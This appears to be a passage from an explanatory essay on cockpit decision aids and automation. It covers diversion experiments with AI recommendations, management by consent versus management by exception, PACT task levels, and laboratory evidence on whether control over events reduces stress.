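Now the pilot raises the crosswind limit to 20 knots. Alder's crosswind subscore becomes (20 − 18)/20 = +0.10, and Birch's becomes (20 − 12)/20 = +0.40. The totals are 0.90 for Alder and 0.70 for Birch, so Alder moves to the top, although the crosswind there is still 18 knots.

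This edit makes sense if the pilot knows the aircraft can safely land in an 18-knot crosswind, but it is dangerous if the pilot simply wanted to go to Alder. The formula also doesn't account for runway closures, so if Alder's only runway is about to close, no change to these three limits will lower its score.

### Four versions and three diversions

The 32 pilots, 30 first officers and two captains, came from four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each flew a desktop Airbus A320 simulator alone, with the tablet alongside. The researchers split them into four groups of eight, and each group used one version of the aid.

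All versions had a map and a table of nearby airports, with the runway, weather, flight time and fuel on arrival for each. The plain and recommendation versions showed these only once an emergency had begun. The plain version had no AI features. The recommendation version sorted the table by score, marked up to three recommended airports, and let pilots edit the criteria.

The continuous version was available from the start of the flight. It coloured possible problems yellow or red but never recommended an airport. These hints changed to suit the type of emergency once the pilot entered it. For example, a 16-knot crosswind might have no colour in normal flight but trigger a warning after an engine failure. The combined version gave hints in normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

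Even the plain version improved on most cockpits because it put the information on one screen. The experiment therefore compared AI features with a good table and did not test pilots working without an aid.

Every pilot faced the same three diversions in the same order. They thought aloud and announced which airport they chose, but did not have to fly there. The researchers told them that the AI used only the information in the table, and encouraged them to think of anything they would consider on a real flight.

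In the first scenario, an engine failed on a flight from Geneva to London. The aid recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with good facilities, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose it. The researchers designed this scenario to give the pilots some initial trust in the aid.

The second scenario was meant to make pilots disagree with the aid. A passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the aid recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots, who had helped design the scenarios, had said they would rather stay in Europe and fly to Faro or back to Tenerife. But in the experiment, 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight with the plain version, which made no recommendation. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer. Because pilots with the plain version made the same choice, the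 scenario provides little evidence on whether pilots refuse advice they dislike.

In the third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before a flight from Egypt was due to land. The aid recommended Hanover, the usual alternate, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. It had no information about the other Hamburg flights that would also divert there. Berlin, Dresden and Leipzig were sound alternatives, but the researchers had given them slightly worse weather to make Hanover look attractive. Pilots who asked what their airline wanted learned that it preferred Hanover, Berlin or Düsseldorf.

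### The choice after Hamburg closed

Zhang and colleagues counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic. Pilots who said they would ask air traffic control about the traffic there learned that Hanover was already running out of room.

| Version of the aid | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Rejected Hanover because of traffic | Risk of the flawed choice, relative to the plain version (95% confidence interval) |
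|---|---|---|---|
| Plain table, no AI | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 times (0.92 to 39) |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 times (0.56 to 28) |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 times (0.39 to 23) |

All three confidence intervals are very wide and include a relative risk of 1, which would mean no difference. The researchers also ran a one-sided test for increased risk, using a method suited to small samples. The increase was significant for recommendations (p = 0.02) but not for hints (p = 0.14) or the combined version (p = 0.28). The experiment can't establish that the combined version is safer than recommendations alone. Applying the same test to the difference between those two groups, six pilots and three, gives a p-value of about 0.16.

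The pilots' other choices are stronger evidence of steering. Seven of the eight pilots with the plain table went to Berlin. None of the eight with recommendations did, and the program had not recommended it. The two in that group who did not choose Hanover went elsewhere, one to Düsseldorf and one to Frankfurt. The difference in how many chose Berlin is hard to attribute to chance, although the researchers had not set out to test it. The recommendations therefore changed where pilots went, which is not always harmful.

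The plain version's lead over the combined version also disappears if we count only the pilots who rejected Hanover because of traffic, which leaves five for each version. Two other pilots with the plain version avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer, and they never discussed the queue.

Only two of the pilots who were given recommendations thought of the traffic. Both were among the three in their group who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options. This fits the idea that forward reasoning helps pilots notice what the aid has left out. Pilots who ignore recommendations may also be more thorough, and would have thought of the traffic with any screen.

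Even without a recommendation, the aid's hints misled some pilots. The aid showed Berlin's slightly wet runways in red. Pilots who saw the same information without the colour either said it was not critical or did not mention it. Many of those who saw it in red also judged the runways safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One said they had considered Hanover because red never looks good to them.

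### Decision times

After the engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided faster on average than those with the plain table. Recommendations saved 85 seconds, hints 99 and the combination 119. The intervals are wide here too. For recommendations alone, the interval runs from 4 seconds slower to 174 seconds faster, so this saving is not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The three AI versions did not differ significantly from one another.

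In the heart-attack scenario, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference was also not statistically significant (p = 0.07). After Hamburg closed, there was no measurable difference in decision times, probably because the pilots had no reason to hurry.

Zhang and colleagues expected recommendations to be faster than hints, but they were not. Pilots who followed the hints over the sea had often already chosen Casablanca for any urgent problem. When the combined version then recommended Casablanca, it confirmed their plan. Pilots with recommendations alone got the same recommendation but still had to check the airport.

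Part of the time saving came from moving the work earlier. The researchers started the clock when the pilot called up the aid or switched it to emergency mode, so the measured times exclude any planning during the cruise. Doing that work before an emergency is still useful, but the total effort may not have been any smaller.

Early planning also helped less when the situation changed. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved so far that they had to reassess the airports. Before the Hamburg closure, most had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing, but they then needed an airport close to their destination and had plenty of time to find it.

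The researchers recorded decisions, times and comments, but did not measure stress. Measuring it would not have shown whether freedom to choose reduces stress, because all four groups were equally free to choose any airport. The experiment also had only one pilot in the cockpit. On an airliner, the other pilot might have asked about traffic at Hanover or agreed with the tablet.

### Wrong advice that matched what pilots believed

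Wrong advice can be hard to reject when it agrees with what a pilot already thinks. In *A Pilot Study* (2025), Arnold, Robertson and colleagues had 23 volunteer pilots fly a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft. They took off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day at maximum weight.

Some pilots had LISA, an assistant that compares the aircraft's state with reports of past accidents. It uses fixed rules and machine learning, and gives short spoken and written alerts without being asked. The control group had Claude 3 Opus, a general language model, with access to aircraft manuals and airport information. It answered typed or spoken questions. The researchers encouraged these pilots to use it but said they did not have to follow its advice.

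On the first flight, the engine did not reach full power, and the pilot had to notice this and abandon the take-off. Everyone in the language-model group took off and crashed, while 80 percent of those with LISA avoided the accident. The second flight, which pilots could attempt up to twice, required the right runway and flap setting and a careful climb out of the mountains. All those with LISA reached a safe altitude, compared with four of the eleven pilots (36 percent) in the control group.

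Nine of those eleven pilots did not consult the language model on the second flight. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, and both crashed. The model recommended extending the flaps slightly, which improves takeoff in most training aircraft, but the Beech's handbook required them to be up in these conditions. The error matched what most of the pilots assumed. Arnold and colleagues describe how a pilot who had doubts "had them put to rest" by the model.

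The wrong advice contributed to the two crashes, but those pilots may have crashed without it, since five of the nine pilots who did not consult the model also crashed. Claude 3 Opus is far weaker than current language models, so its mistakes are a poor guide to how often a newer assistant would be wrong. But an assistant that makes fewer mistakes can still cause this problem, because pilots have little reason to question an answer that confirms what they already believe.

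LISA's success is stronger evidence for the value of good advice than for the value of being free to refuse it, because the researchers did not test whether pilots would reject false alerts. LISA monitored the whole flight and also told pilots what to do, so continuous support does not have to leave the conclusion to the pilot. The timing of advice and its form are separate design choices. Zhang and colleagues changed both when they compared recommendations with hints, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

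### How much control pilots wanted

After the diversion experiment, Zhang and colleagues interviewed all 32 pilots. Thirty said the aid's greatest value was a quick overview of the information. They disagreed about recommendations. Seventeen found them helpful or wanted them added to a version that lacked them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the coloured hints, although seven pilots stressed that the hints had to make sense.

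Pilots who disliked recommendations felt the aid was taking the decision away from them. One, who had used the combined version, described how quickly an instant answer can end the discussion: "if it says so, then we'll take Hanover." Another wanted the human to stay in charge and the AI to have a supporting role.

Five pilots valued being able to edit the criteria behind the ranking. Some changed a limit because they disagreed with it. Others were surprised that their favourite airport was missing from the recommendations, relaxed or removed criteria until it appeared, and then took the result as confirmation. This is partly circular, as with Alder, because the program recommended the airport only after the pilot had changed the criteria. One pilot could not get the preferred airport to appear and reconsidered the choice, which is a better use of a second opinion.

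Pilots also asked to pin airports to the top of the table, hide those they had ruled out and search for ones it did not show. One pilot wanted an empty column for anything the designers had missed. A pilot could use such a column to record the traffic at Hanover, but only if they thought to consider it.

The pilots mostly asked what the figures meant. Seventeen wanted to know what the aid had included, such as whether the flight time covered the approach and whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. A pilot who doesn't know whether 40 minutes of fuel includes the reserve can't judge the airport properly, even if the aid explains its ranking well.

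The pilots disagreed about what the aid should take into account. One wanted it to consider only hard facts such as wind and fuel, and to leave the pilots to weigh the company's wishes and the crew's familiarity with an airport. Another wanted it to recognise when an emergency was serious enough to justify landing outside a normal limit.

Some pilots did not see recommendations as a threat to their authority. They considered it their job to monitor and question the system, whatever it recommended. Fourteen of the 32 said that recommendations and ranking helped them focus quickly on good options. Four added that AI could correct human mistakes, for example by pointing out a good airport the crew did not know well, or something they had overlooked under time pressure.

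Some evidence favors recommendations. The pilots who sketched their own routes in 1994 sometimes missed a headwind that the computer had taken into account, and the NASA crews who preferred Colorado Springs to the top-ranked runway mostly crashed. After Hamburg closed, however, six of the eight pilots with recommendations did not consider the traffic, even though the researchers had told them that the program left it out. The traffic was the reason to reject Hanover, which the pilots had full authority to do.

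Several pilots suggested that the aid should show its recommendation only after they had made their own choice. One captain already asks first officers for their view first, because they tend to agree if the captain names an airport before they do. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments outside aviation in which such a delay made people rely less on wrong advice, but people disliked the delay and had no help while making their first choice. Continuous hints could provide some of that help. The delay would be suitable when the destination has closed and there is an hour of flying left, but not when there is a fire on board.

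## Automation that asks for consent before it acts

When a tablet recommends flying to Hanover, the crew still has to fly the aircraft there. A flight computer can also carry out its own proposal, by working out a new route and steering the aircraft along it. Its designers must therefore decide whether it waits for the pilots to agree (management by consent) or goes ahead unless they object (management by exception). Pilots strongly prefer management by consent, but in simulators they have often agreed to proposals they should have refused.

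### One runway change under both arrangements

Suppose an airliner is descending towards an airport with two parallel runways. The crew have programmed the flight computer to land on the left one and to cross a point 20 miles out at 8,000 feet. The controller moves them to the right runway and sends the change by data link, as a text message that the computer can load directly.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains that the Boeing 757's flight computer, like those of many other Boeings, deletes the stored altitude limits when the landing runway changes. The designers assumed that pilots would want to plan the descent again, because a new runway often means landing in the opposite direction. But when the new runway is parallel to the old one, the controller still expects the aircraft to keep to the old limits.

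In the consent version of this invented case, the new route appears as a dashed line and stays dashed until a pilot presses "execute". In the exception version, the same line appears, but the computer adopts the route after 20 seconds unless a pilot presses "cancel".

| What the crew do | Management by consent | Management by exception |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the missing limit and refuse | The old route stays in force while they correct the new one | The same, if they press "cancel" within 20 seconds |
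| Do not respond | The aircraft continues towards the left runway | The aircraft heads for the right runway with no altitude limit |
| Approve without noticing | The aircraft heads for the right runway with no altitude limit | The same |

The two arrangements differ only when the crew do not respond, and neither is always safe. Under consent, a crew who are busy on the radio avoid the faulty route, but they also keep flying towards a runway that the controller may have given to another aircraft. Under exception, they get the runway change without delay, along with any errors in it. Silence under exception is also ambiguous, because the pilot may have approved the change or may not have looked at it.

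### Choosing when to object

Management by exception relies on people to step in at the right moment. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied this in air traffic control, where planners wanted aircraft to choose their own routes and controllers to act only when something went wrong. The researchers taught working controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of the planned system, then gave them simulated incidents to resolve together, including communication failures and a cabin depressurisation.

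Controllers faced problems whether they stepped in early or late. Stepping in early was appealing but hard to justify, because it held up traffic, added to their own work, and might have been unnecessary if the pilots could solve the problem themselves. Stepping in late meant taking over a situation that might already be getting worse. An automatic alarm did not solve this, because its threshold would typically set it off too early or too late.

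Dekker and Woods also cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants. Supervisors there could see little of what the automation was doing and did not know how their own actions would interfere with its corrections, so they often let faults grow. A pilot with a 20-second countdown is better off than these supervisors because the pilot has a definite proposal to reject. But if the time runs out before the pilot has understood the proposal, the pilot can only override a manoeuvre that has already begun.

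### Consent inferred from a pilot's behaviour

In a fighter, even pressing a key for every proposal may take too long. *A UAV Pilot's Associate* (Cox, 2009) describes the Pilot's Associate programme, which the US defence research agency DARPA and the US Air Force ran from 1986 through 1992. The Associate analysed the aircraft's systems and surroundings and gave the pilot tactical recommendations in real time.

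Its designers wanted the software to work out what the pilot was trying to do. *A Performance Modelling Approach to Intelligent Decision Support Systems*, by McCoy and Boys, two engineers from McDonnell Aircraft and Texas Instruments, lists three sources of evidence. A pilot could give a simple command, or a complex one that the software would break into steps. The software could also infer an unspoken intention from what the pilot did, or failed to do, in the current situation. It could then recommend or perform the next action. For example, if a pilot opened the systems menu after signs of engine trouble, the software could bring up the detailed engine page.

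Inferring consent from behaviour saves the pilot from answering questions, but it makes a refusal harder to express because one action can serve several purposes. McCoy and Boys recognised this problem and proposed narrowing the possible purposes in stages, using the phase of the mission, nearby threats and the other tasks in progress. If an action did not fit the expected procedure, either the software had misread the pilot or the pilot had started something new.

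The US Army's later version, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, let helicopter crews see and correct the software's guesses. Miller (1999), in *User Acceptance of an Intelligent User Interface*, describes it as a five-year, $80 million programme. Four small lit buttons on each pilot's panel showed the inferred mission phase and the most important current task for the pilot, the copilot and the software. Pilots could press a button to replace a wrong guess.

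Crews could also authorise ways of dividing each task in advance. For instance, the copilot could handle a report on an enemy sighting, the software could prepare it for the copilot's approval, or the software could send it alone. The crew could permit all three and mark one as strongly preferred. The software would then weigh that preference against other benefits, such as a lower workload.

Eight pilots, in four crews, tested the system in Boeing's simulator in early 1998, but without the task sharing, which the developers had run out of time and money to include. This version was closer to management by exception. The software changed the displays, moved pop-up windows and zoomed the map without first getting the pilots' approval, and the pilots corrected it when they disagreed. They reported doing so between "seldom" and "now and then". They could switch off any of these functions, but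 all eight left every one on during their full missions.

The pilots also rated their workload lower with the associate (46 points) than on missions with the same advanced equipment but no associate (57 points). Their frustration ratings, the part of the workload scale closest to stress, fell from 53 to 46, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test can't show the effect of asking for consent, because the software did not ask for it.

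### PACT and agreements made before take-off

From the late 1980s, specialists in aviation medicine considered a "safety net" that would take control from a fighter pilot who had blacked out or become disoriented. Taylor, Brown and Dickson, in *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, recall that overriding the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The British Ministry of Defence's three-year Cognitive Cockpit project therefore looked for a way to let the machine act while the pilot kept authority over it.

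The result was PACT (pilot authorisation and control of tasks). The pilot gives each task one of six levels, forming what the designers call a contract with the automation.

| PACT level | What the computer does | What happens if the pilot does not respond |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | Nothing | The task waits for the pilot |
| 1, At Call | Advises if asked | The task waits for the pilot |
| 2, Advisory | Advises | The task waits for the pilot |
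| 3, In Support | Advises, and acts if the pilot authorises it | The computer takes no action |
| 4, Direct Support | Advises, and acts unless the pilot revokes it | The computer acts |
| Automatic | Acts by itself, though the pilot can interrupt | The computer acts |

Level 3 is management by consent and level 4 is management by exception. Pilots could keep their usual settings, choose new ones while planning the mission, or change them in flight by voice, touch screen or switches on the throttle and stick. They could also agree to rules that changed a level automatically. For example, releasing chaff, the metallic strips that confuse enemy radar, might be fully automatic at first but drop to level 4 when less than 30 percent of the supply was left.

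Taylor and colleagues worked through a strike mission set between 2015 and 2020. When a missile radar detects the aircraft, the computer offers to jam the radar, at level 3, and announces that it is about to release chaff, a task that is by then at level 4. If the pilot does nothing, the computer releases the chaff but doesn't jam the radar. The pilot therefore has to remember which tasks need a "yes" to go ahead and which need a "no" to stop them, while a missile may be on its way.

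A missile then explodes close to the aircraft and causes a fuel leak. Choosing a new route is at level 2, so the computer proposes two routes to safety and recommends the first. The pilot asks for details of both, switches between the two maps and accepts the recommendation, which requires a climb to 20,000 feet and a new heading. But the aircraft does not climb or turn, and it loses height while the pilot is still looking down at the route information.

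Sensors that track the pilot's gaze and bodily state indicate stress, and the computer changes several levels under rules agreed before the flight. It starts advising on flight control without being asked. Electronic countermeasures and flares move from level 3 to level 4, so the computer now carries out those tasks unless the pilot objects. Evasive manoeuvres drop from level 3 to level 2 because fuel is short. The changes appear on a screen where the pilot can query or reverse them. When this pilot asks for the reason, the answer is "Reduced pilot capacity".

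A pilot who is concentrating on something more urgent may also fail to respond, and being asked would then not protect them just when the computer had misjudged the situation. Because the pilot agreed to this beforehand, it is more acceptable than a surprise takeover, as long as they remember what they agreed to.

The project demonstrated PACT to the ministry at Farnborough in March 2001. A test pilot flew the original mission repeatedly, and Taylor and colleagues added the episode of disorientation in a later walk-through on paper. The demonstration showed that the scheme could work as designed, but it did not measure whether pilots refused bad proposals more often with PACT than with simpler automation.

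### What 206 airline pilots preferred

Olson, a US Air Force major, and Nadine Sarter, who also worked on the icing-display experiment, asked 206 airline pilots to compare management by consent, management by exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent and most often cited control as the reason. That fits the idea of perceived control, a person's belief that they can influence what happens, but the survey did not measure stress.

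Pilots' preference shifted towards management by exception when time was short, workload was high or the task mattered less. The lower importance of the task fits what the helicopter crews did when they let software rearrange their displays. Time pressure and high workload are harder to reconcile with the case for consent, because an emergency often brings both. A pilot who wants the final say on an ordinary flight may be glad to give up some of that control after an engine failure.

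The pilots also had reason to want a say in what the automation did. It had surprised 78.2 percent of them, and substantial numbers found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both. An override that is too easy can happen by accident. Olson reports that more than 75 percent of the override problems described by pilots of computerised airliners concerned reprogramming the system, and the rest concerned taking over by hand. A pilot can usually disconnect the autopilot with one press, but getting the computer to fly a different plan takes longer.

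### Thirty pilots and eight flawed proposals

Pilots may prefer to be asked for consent but not use it well. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilots a reason to refuse or step in. In some descents the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others the automation carried out a sound instruction inappropriately.

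Pilots often failed to detect the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They did worst when the fault lay in how the automation carried out the instruction, and most often missed it when the automation did more than they expected. In the runway change, for example, a pilot who has asked for a new runway will check that it appears, but has no particular reason to check whether an altitude limit has disappeared. Olson confirms that pilots often missed that deletion.

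The experiment also varied the design of the displays. Olson and Sarter concluded from the pilots' performance and their remarks as they flew that the failures resulted from a combination of poor feedback about what the system was going to do and the pilots' difficulty predicting it for themselves.

Olson's 1999 doctoral thesis examined the same three factors, together with trust. In the results Olson gives, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page containing the evidence of one error still missed it, because the page was crowded with similar-looking numbers.

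In another case, the instruction was to descend to an altitude higher than the aircraft's own. Pilots were less likely to notice the error when the system had loaded the instruction into the autopilot for them, possibly because they had not entered the altitude themselves. When the aircraft began to climb, some lost time looking for a fault in the autopilot. Across the study, the pilots most likely to miss the automation's mistakes had between 600 and 1,500 hours on their aircraft type. Olson suggests that they had forgotten some of their initial training and did not yet have enough experience to replace it.

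The same thing happened on a real flight in December 1995. The crew of an American Airlines Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, had accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and were short of time. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the flight computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá. On a 757, a route change takes effect only after a pilot confirms it. The aircraft turned almost all the way round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to notice the turn, and the aircraft hit the terrain.

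### How much protection consent adds

A little arithmetic separates two ways in which consent might protect a crew. Let s be the share of proposals that the crew are too busy to answer, and let d be the share of faulty proposals they recognise as faulty among those they do answer. The chance that a faulty proposal takes effect is then:

under consent: (1 − s)(1 − d)

under exception: s + (1 − s)(1 − d)

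As an invented example, suppose the crew leaves 10 percent of proposals unanswered (s = 0.1) and catches 60 percent of the faulty ones it does answer (d = 0.6). A faulty proposal then gets through 36 percent of the time under consent and 46 percent under exception. If time pressure reduces d to 0.2, the figures rise to 72 and 82 percent. In both cases, consent blocks the 10 percent of faulty proposals the crew never answers but has no effect on those it approves by mistake. Consent also holds up the 10 percent of good proposals that go unanswered.

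The formula assumes that pilots are equally good at spotting faults under management by consent and management by exception, which may be wrong. Having to press a key could make them check more carefully, but pressing it dozens of times a day could become a habit. Olson and Sarter studied only management by consent, so their experiment can't show which effect is larger, or whether the pilots would have done better or worse under management by exception. It does show that asking for pilots' consent is weak protection when they can't see what they are agreeing to.

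### Making consent more informed

The most direct remedy is to show pilots the consequences before asking for consent. Olson recommends displays that show what the automation is about to do and why, using sounds or colour changes to draw attention to anything important. A side view of the descent is easier to judge than a column of altitudes. For the runway change, it could show the deleted limit in a warning colour beside the "execute" prompt, so that the pilot could find the deletion without first suspecting it. More information is not enough by itself, because the quarter of pilots who missed the error on the crowded page had the information in front of them.

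Olson cites research in which the second pilot caught relatively few errors, because both pilots understood the situation and the automation in similar ways. Another approach used software called the "agenda manager" to infer the pilots' goals from what they said and did, and to look for conflicts with the goals programmed into the automation. By 2001 it had been only partly successful.

Designers can also reduce the number of requests by grouping them. PACT let pilots set a level for a whole group of related tasks, called a script or play, and the Pilot's Associate was meant to accept one complex command and work out the steps. A busy pilot then has fewer interruptions and perhaps more attention for each request. But a group can hide a bad item among good ones. The runway change is one such group, since one press of "execute" approves both the new runway and the loss of the altitude limit.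 The pilot needs to see each item and be able to refuse one without losing the rest, which the crew of the King Air over Colorado could not do with their emergency landing system.

Agreeing limits before the flight lets the crew make some decisions when they have time to think. An airline crew might let the computer load any runway change that doesn't affect the altitude limits and require consent for all others. This would match the surveyed pilots' willingness to accept management by exception for less important tasks, and the computer would ask only when a decision was needed. But it would work only for side effects that someone had identified in advance. In the British mission, the pilot had agreed to the rules on the ground but still had to ask in the air why the levels had changed.

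## Why freedom to refuse might reduce stress

Pilots prefer automation that asks for their consent, and most often say the reason is control. It doesn't follow that freedom to refuse makes them less stressed. That claim rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Pilots who are free to decline advice feel more in control.
2. People who feel more in control are less stressed when the demands on them are high.
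3. The effort and responsibility of choosing do not cancel this benefit.

If all three are true, freedom to decline lowers stress. The comparison is between an aid that pilots can decline and the same aid when they must follow it, not between having an aid and having none. A captain without a tablet can already land at any airport in reach, so if crews become calmer once they have one, the cause is probably something other than extra freedom, such as less work or better information.

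### Three theories of control and stress

In 1973 the psychologist James Averill divided control over an unpleasant event into three kinds. Behavioural control is acting directly on the situation, such as disconnecting an autopilot that is turning the wrong way. Cognitive control is reducing uncertainty or making sense of events, such as learning why a decision aid ranks an airport low. Decisional control is having a choice among courses of action, such as being free to choose an airport other than the first on the aid's list.

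Ten years later, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, Averill (1983) gave the example of a nervous passenger who becomes carefree, or even reckless, when driving. But he stressed that each kind of control can raise stress or leave it unchanged, and that one kind can cancel or reverse the effect of another. For example, a pilot who can choose from five airports but gets no explanation of their ranking has plenty of choice but little certainty. Averill thought that psychologists, himself included, were biased towards seeing control as good.

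In *Stress, Appraisal, and Coping* (1984), Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman explained why the same event can affect two people differently. A person judges what is at stake (primary appraisal) and what they can do about it (secondary appraisal), and revises both judgements as events unfold. Stress arises when the demands seem to exceed the person's resources. After an engine failure, freedom to decline mainly affects the secondary appraisal, because the captain knows they can reject a poor recommendation about where to land.

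Offering people a way out can also make a situation seem more dangerous. In *The Contribution of Nondeprivation Factors in the Production of Sensory Deprivation Effects*, Orne and Scheibe (1964) put people in the same physical surroundings but gave some of them cues that isolation might harm them, including a "panic button". Those people showed more of the symptoms expected from sensory deprivation. In the same way, a large "reject" button beside every recommendation might lead pilots to think the advice is often wrong.

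Robert Karasek's demand-control model, published in 1979, deals with jobs. It predicts the most strain where demands are high and workers have little say over how they meet them. There are two ways to write this, with D for demands, C for control, and a, b and c as positive constants:

strain = aD − bC

strain = aD − bC − cDC

In the first version, one more unit of control lowers strain by b, however demanding the job. In the second, it lowers strain by b + cD, so control helps most when demands are highest. The second version would make a stronger case for a veto in emergencies, but a 1999 review by Margot van der Doef and Stan Maes found less consistent support for it than for the simpler prediction that demanding jobs with little control cause the most strain. The model also describes jobs that people hold for months or years, so it is a weak basis for predicting stress during a 20-minute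 diversion.

### Laboratory evidence

The psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer ran probably the best-known test of whether people benefit from having control they don't use. They exposed people to bursts of loud noise and gave some of them a button that would stop it, but asked them to press it only if they had to. Most never did. Klein, Faraday and Quigley summarise the results in *Gender Differences in Biobehavioral Aftereffects of Stress* (2004). After the noise stopped, people gave up sooner, tolerated less frustration and did worse on tasks, but these effects were weaker if they had believed they could control the noise. The effects were also weaker if the noise had been predictable, so information alone could help.

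*The effects of actual and potential stressor control* is also relevant to unused control. In its two experiments, people with control showed less bodily stress while they waited for something unpleasant. The other differences, including those in how stressed people said they felt, were not reliable.

Many researchers measure stress through cortisol, a hormone that helps the body mobilise energy. Dickerson and Kemeny (2004) combined 208 laboratory studies in *Acute Stressors and Cortisol Responses*. Cortisol rose by an average of 0.52 standard deviations in tasks that people could not control and by 0.16 in tasks they could. They also grouped the studies by whether people had to perform a task and whether others might judge them on it.

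| Type of task | Studies | Average change in cortisol (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, such as watching a film | 21 | −0.07 |
| Performance, controllable and not judged | 24 | −0.08 |
| Performance, uncontrollable only | 69 | 0.32 |
| Performance, judged only | 43 | 0.35 |
| Performance, uncontrollable and judged | 51 | 0.92 |

The first two averages are not significantly different from zero. Cortisol was still raised 41 to 60 minutes after tasks that were both uncontrollable and judged, but it returned to normal within 40 minutes after the other tasks.

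We know less about control than these figures suggest. Tasks counted as uncontrollable if, for instance, participants could not complete them, were harassed by the experimenter, or were falsely told they had failed. Failing and being harassed are unpleasant in themselves. Of the six papers Dickerson and Kemeny cite in which researchers varied control directly, three found the expected effect on cortisol and three did not. In another experiment, a lack of control did not raise cortisol during simulated driving, which is closer to flying than most laboratory tasks are.

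Liu, Wu and colleagues (2021) cite the driving experiment in *The Relationship Between Perceived Control and Hypothalamic–Pituitary–Adrenal Axis Reactivity* and suggest that such results vary because people in the same situation feel different amounts of control. They had 54 students defend themselves against an accusation of theft in front of three people, then count down from 1,022 in steps of 13. Students who felt more in control had a smaller rise in cortisol (a correlation of −0.41). But all the students rated their control only afterwards, so those who stayed calm may have concluded that they had been in control. Students who felt more in control also tended to start with higher cortisol, which could have left less room for a rise.

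The most useful experiment for the cockpit argument varied only people's control over unpleasant events and kept the events the same. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave 130 people mild electric shocks and bursts of noise. Fifty of them could end each burst by pressing the right key. For the other 80, the keys did nothing, and the bursts lasted as long as the average for people with control (about nine seconds). Another 38 people received no shocks or noise.

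People with working keys rated their control at 3.4 out of 7, compared with about 2.4 for those without, and felt less helpless. But their anxiety and depression changed by about as much as in the group without control, and control reduced the rise in negative mood only among women. The experiment therefore supports the second premise if stress means helplessness, but not if it means anxiety.

People's sense of control also did not always match the control they had. Meier and colleagues identified 52 people whose sense of control stayed at a medium level throughout, and 31 of them had no control. People whose sense of control stayed low felt more helpless and had a larger rise in depression, even after the researchers accounted for whether their keys worked. The researchers also tried to boost some people's confidence by falsely telling them they were among the best 10 percent at coping,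 but this had no measurable effect. Reminding pilots in a manual that they are in charge may also have little effect.

### When a veto feels like control

A pilot's freedom to refuse can reduce stress only if the pilot believes that refusing would make a difference. The veto may calm a crew with an hour's spare fuel and three good airports within reach, even if they never use it. With a fire on board and only one runway close enough, they would have little control even with a veto. In *Helplessness and perceived pain intensity*, young men's feelings of helplessness rose sharply when they could not control electric shocks and fell when they could.

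The first premise is therefore plausible when the crew have time and an alternative, but doubtful otherwise. This weakens the argument, because the most frightening emergencies often leave the least time.

A veto that doesn't work might still calm a pilot who believes in it. Averill notes that even illusory control can have dramatic benefits. A false belief in control does little harm in a laboratory, but a pilot who wrongly thinks the veto will stop a manoeuvre may wait too long before doing something else.

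### The costs of having to choose

Shanahan and Neufeld (2010), in *Coping with stress*, describe decisional control as putting oneself in the position where something bad is least likely to happen. This takes thought, because it means working out how risky each option is.

More choice soon stops being worth the effort, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose the chance of a failed first approach at any airport is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percent, and the pilot can check the true figure. An airport picked without checking has an average risk of 15 percent. If the pilot checks n airports and picks the best, the average risk is 30/(n + 1) percent, which is 10 percent for two airports, 7.5 for three and 6 for four. Adding a second airport cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, but adding a fourth cuts it by only 1.5, and each check takes about as long as the last. By this reasoning,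 a pilot gains most from having one or two sound alternatives.

Effort can also affect the body. *Personal Control and Environmental Stress* (1986) cites studies in which people's bodily response depended partly on how hard they had to work to exert control. In *Perceived control moderates the influence of active coping* (2010), women who coped actively with pain tended to release more cortisol, but only if they felt they had more control over the pain. The researchers thought this response might be useful, since cortisol helps the body meet a challenge. A pilot who takes charge of an emergency might likewise show more bodily arousal without being worse off.

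Responsibility can be a separate source of stress. In a 1958 experiment that Averill mentions, Joseph Brady and colleagues gave "executive" monkeys a lever that prevented shocks to themselves and a partner. The executives developed ulcers and their partners did not. However, Brady had given the lever to the monkeys that were quickest to use it, and those monkeys may have been more prone to ulcers anyway. In later animal experiments that Dickerson and Kemeny cite, animals with control had a smaller hormone response than those without it.

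Pilots also have to think about blame. If a crew declines the top-ranked airport and runs off the runway at another, investigators can ask why they refused advice that would have worked. Dickerson and Kemeny counted a task as judged if it involved a recording, an audience, or a comparison that might make the participant look bad. An airline cockpit has a voice recorder, a second pilot and, after a refusal, a rejected recommendation to compare with the outcome.

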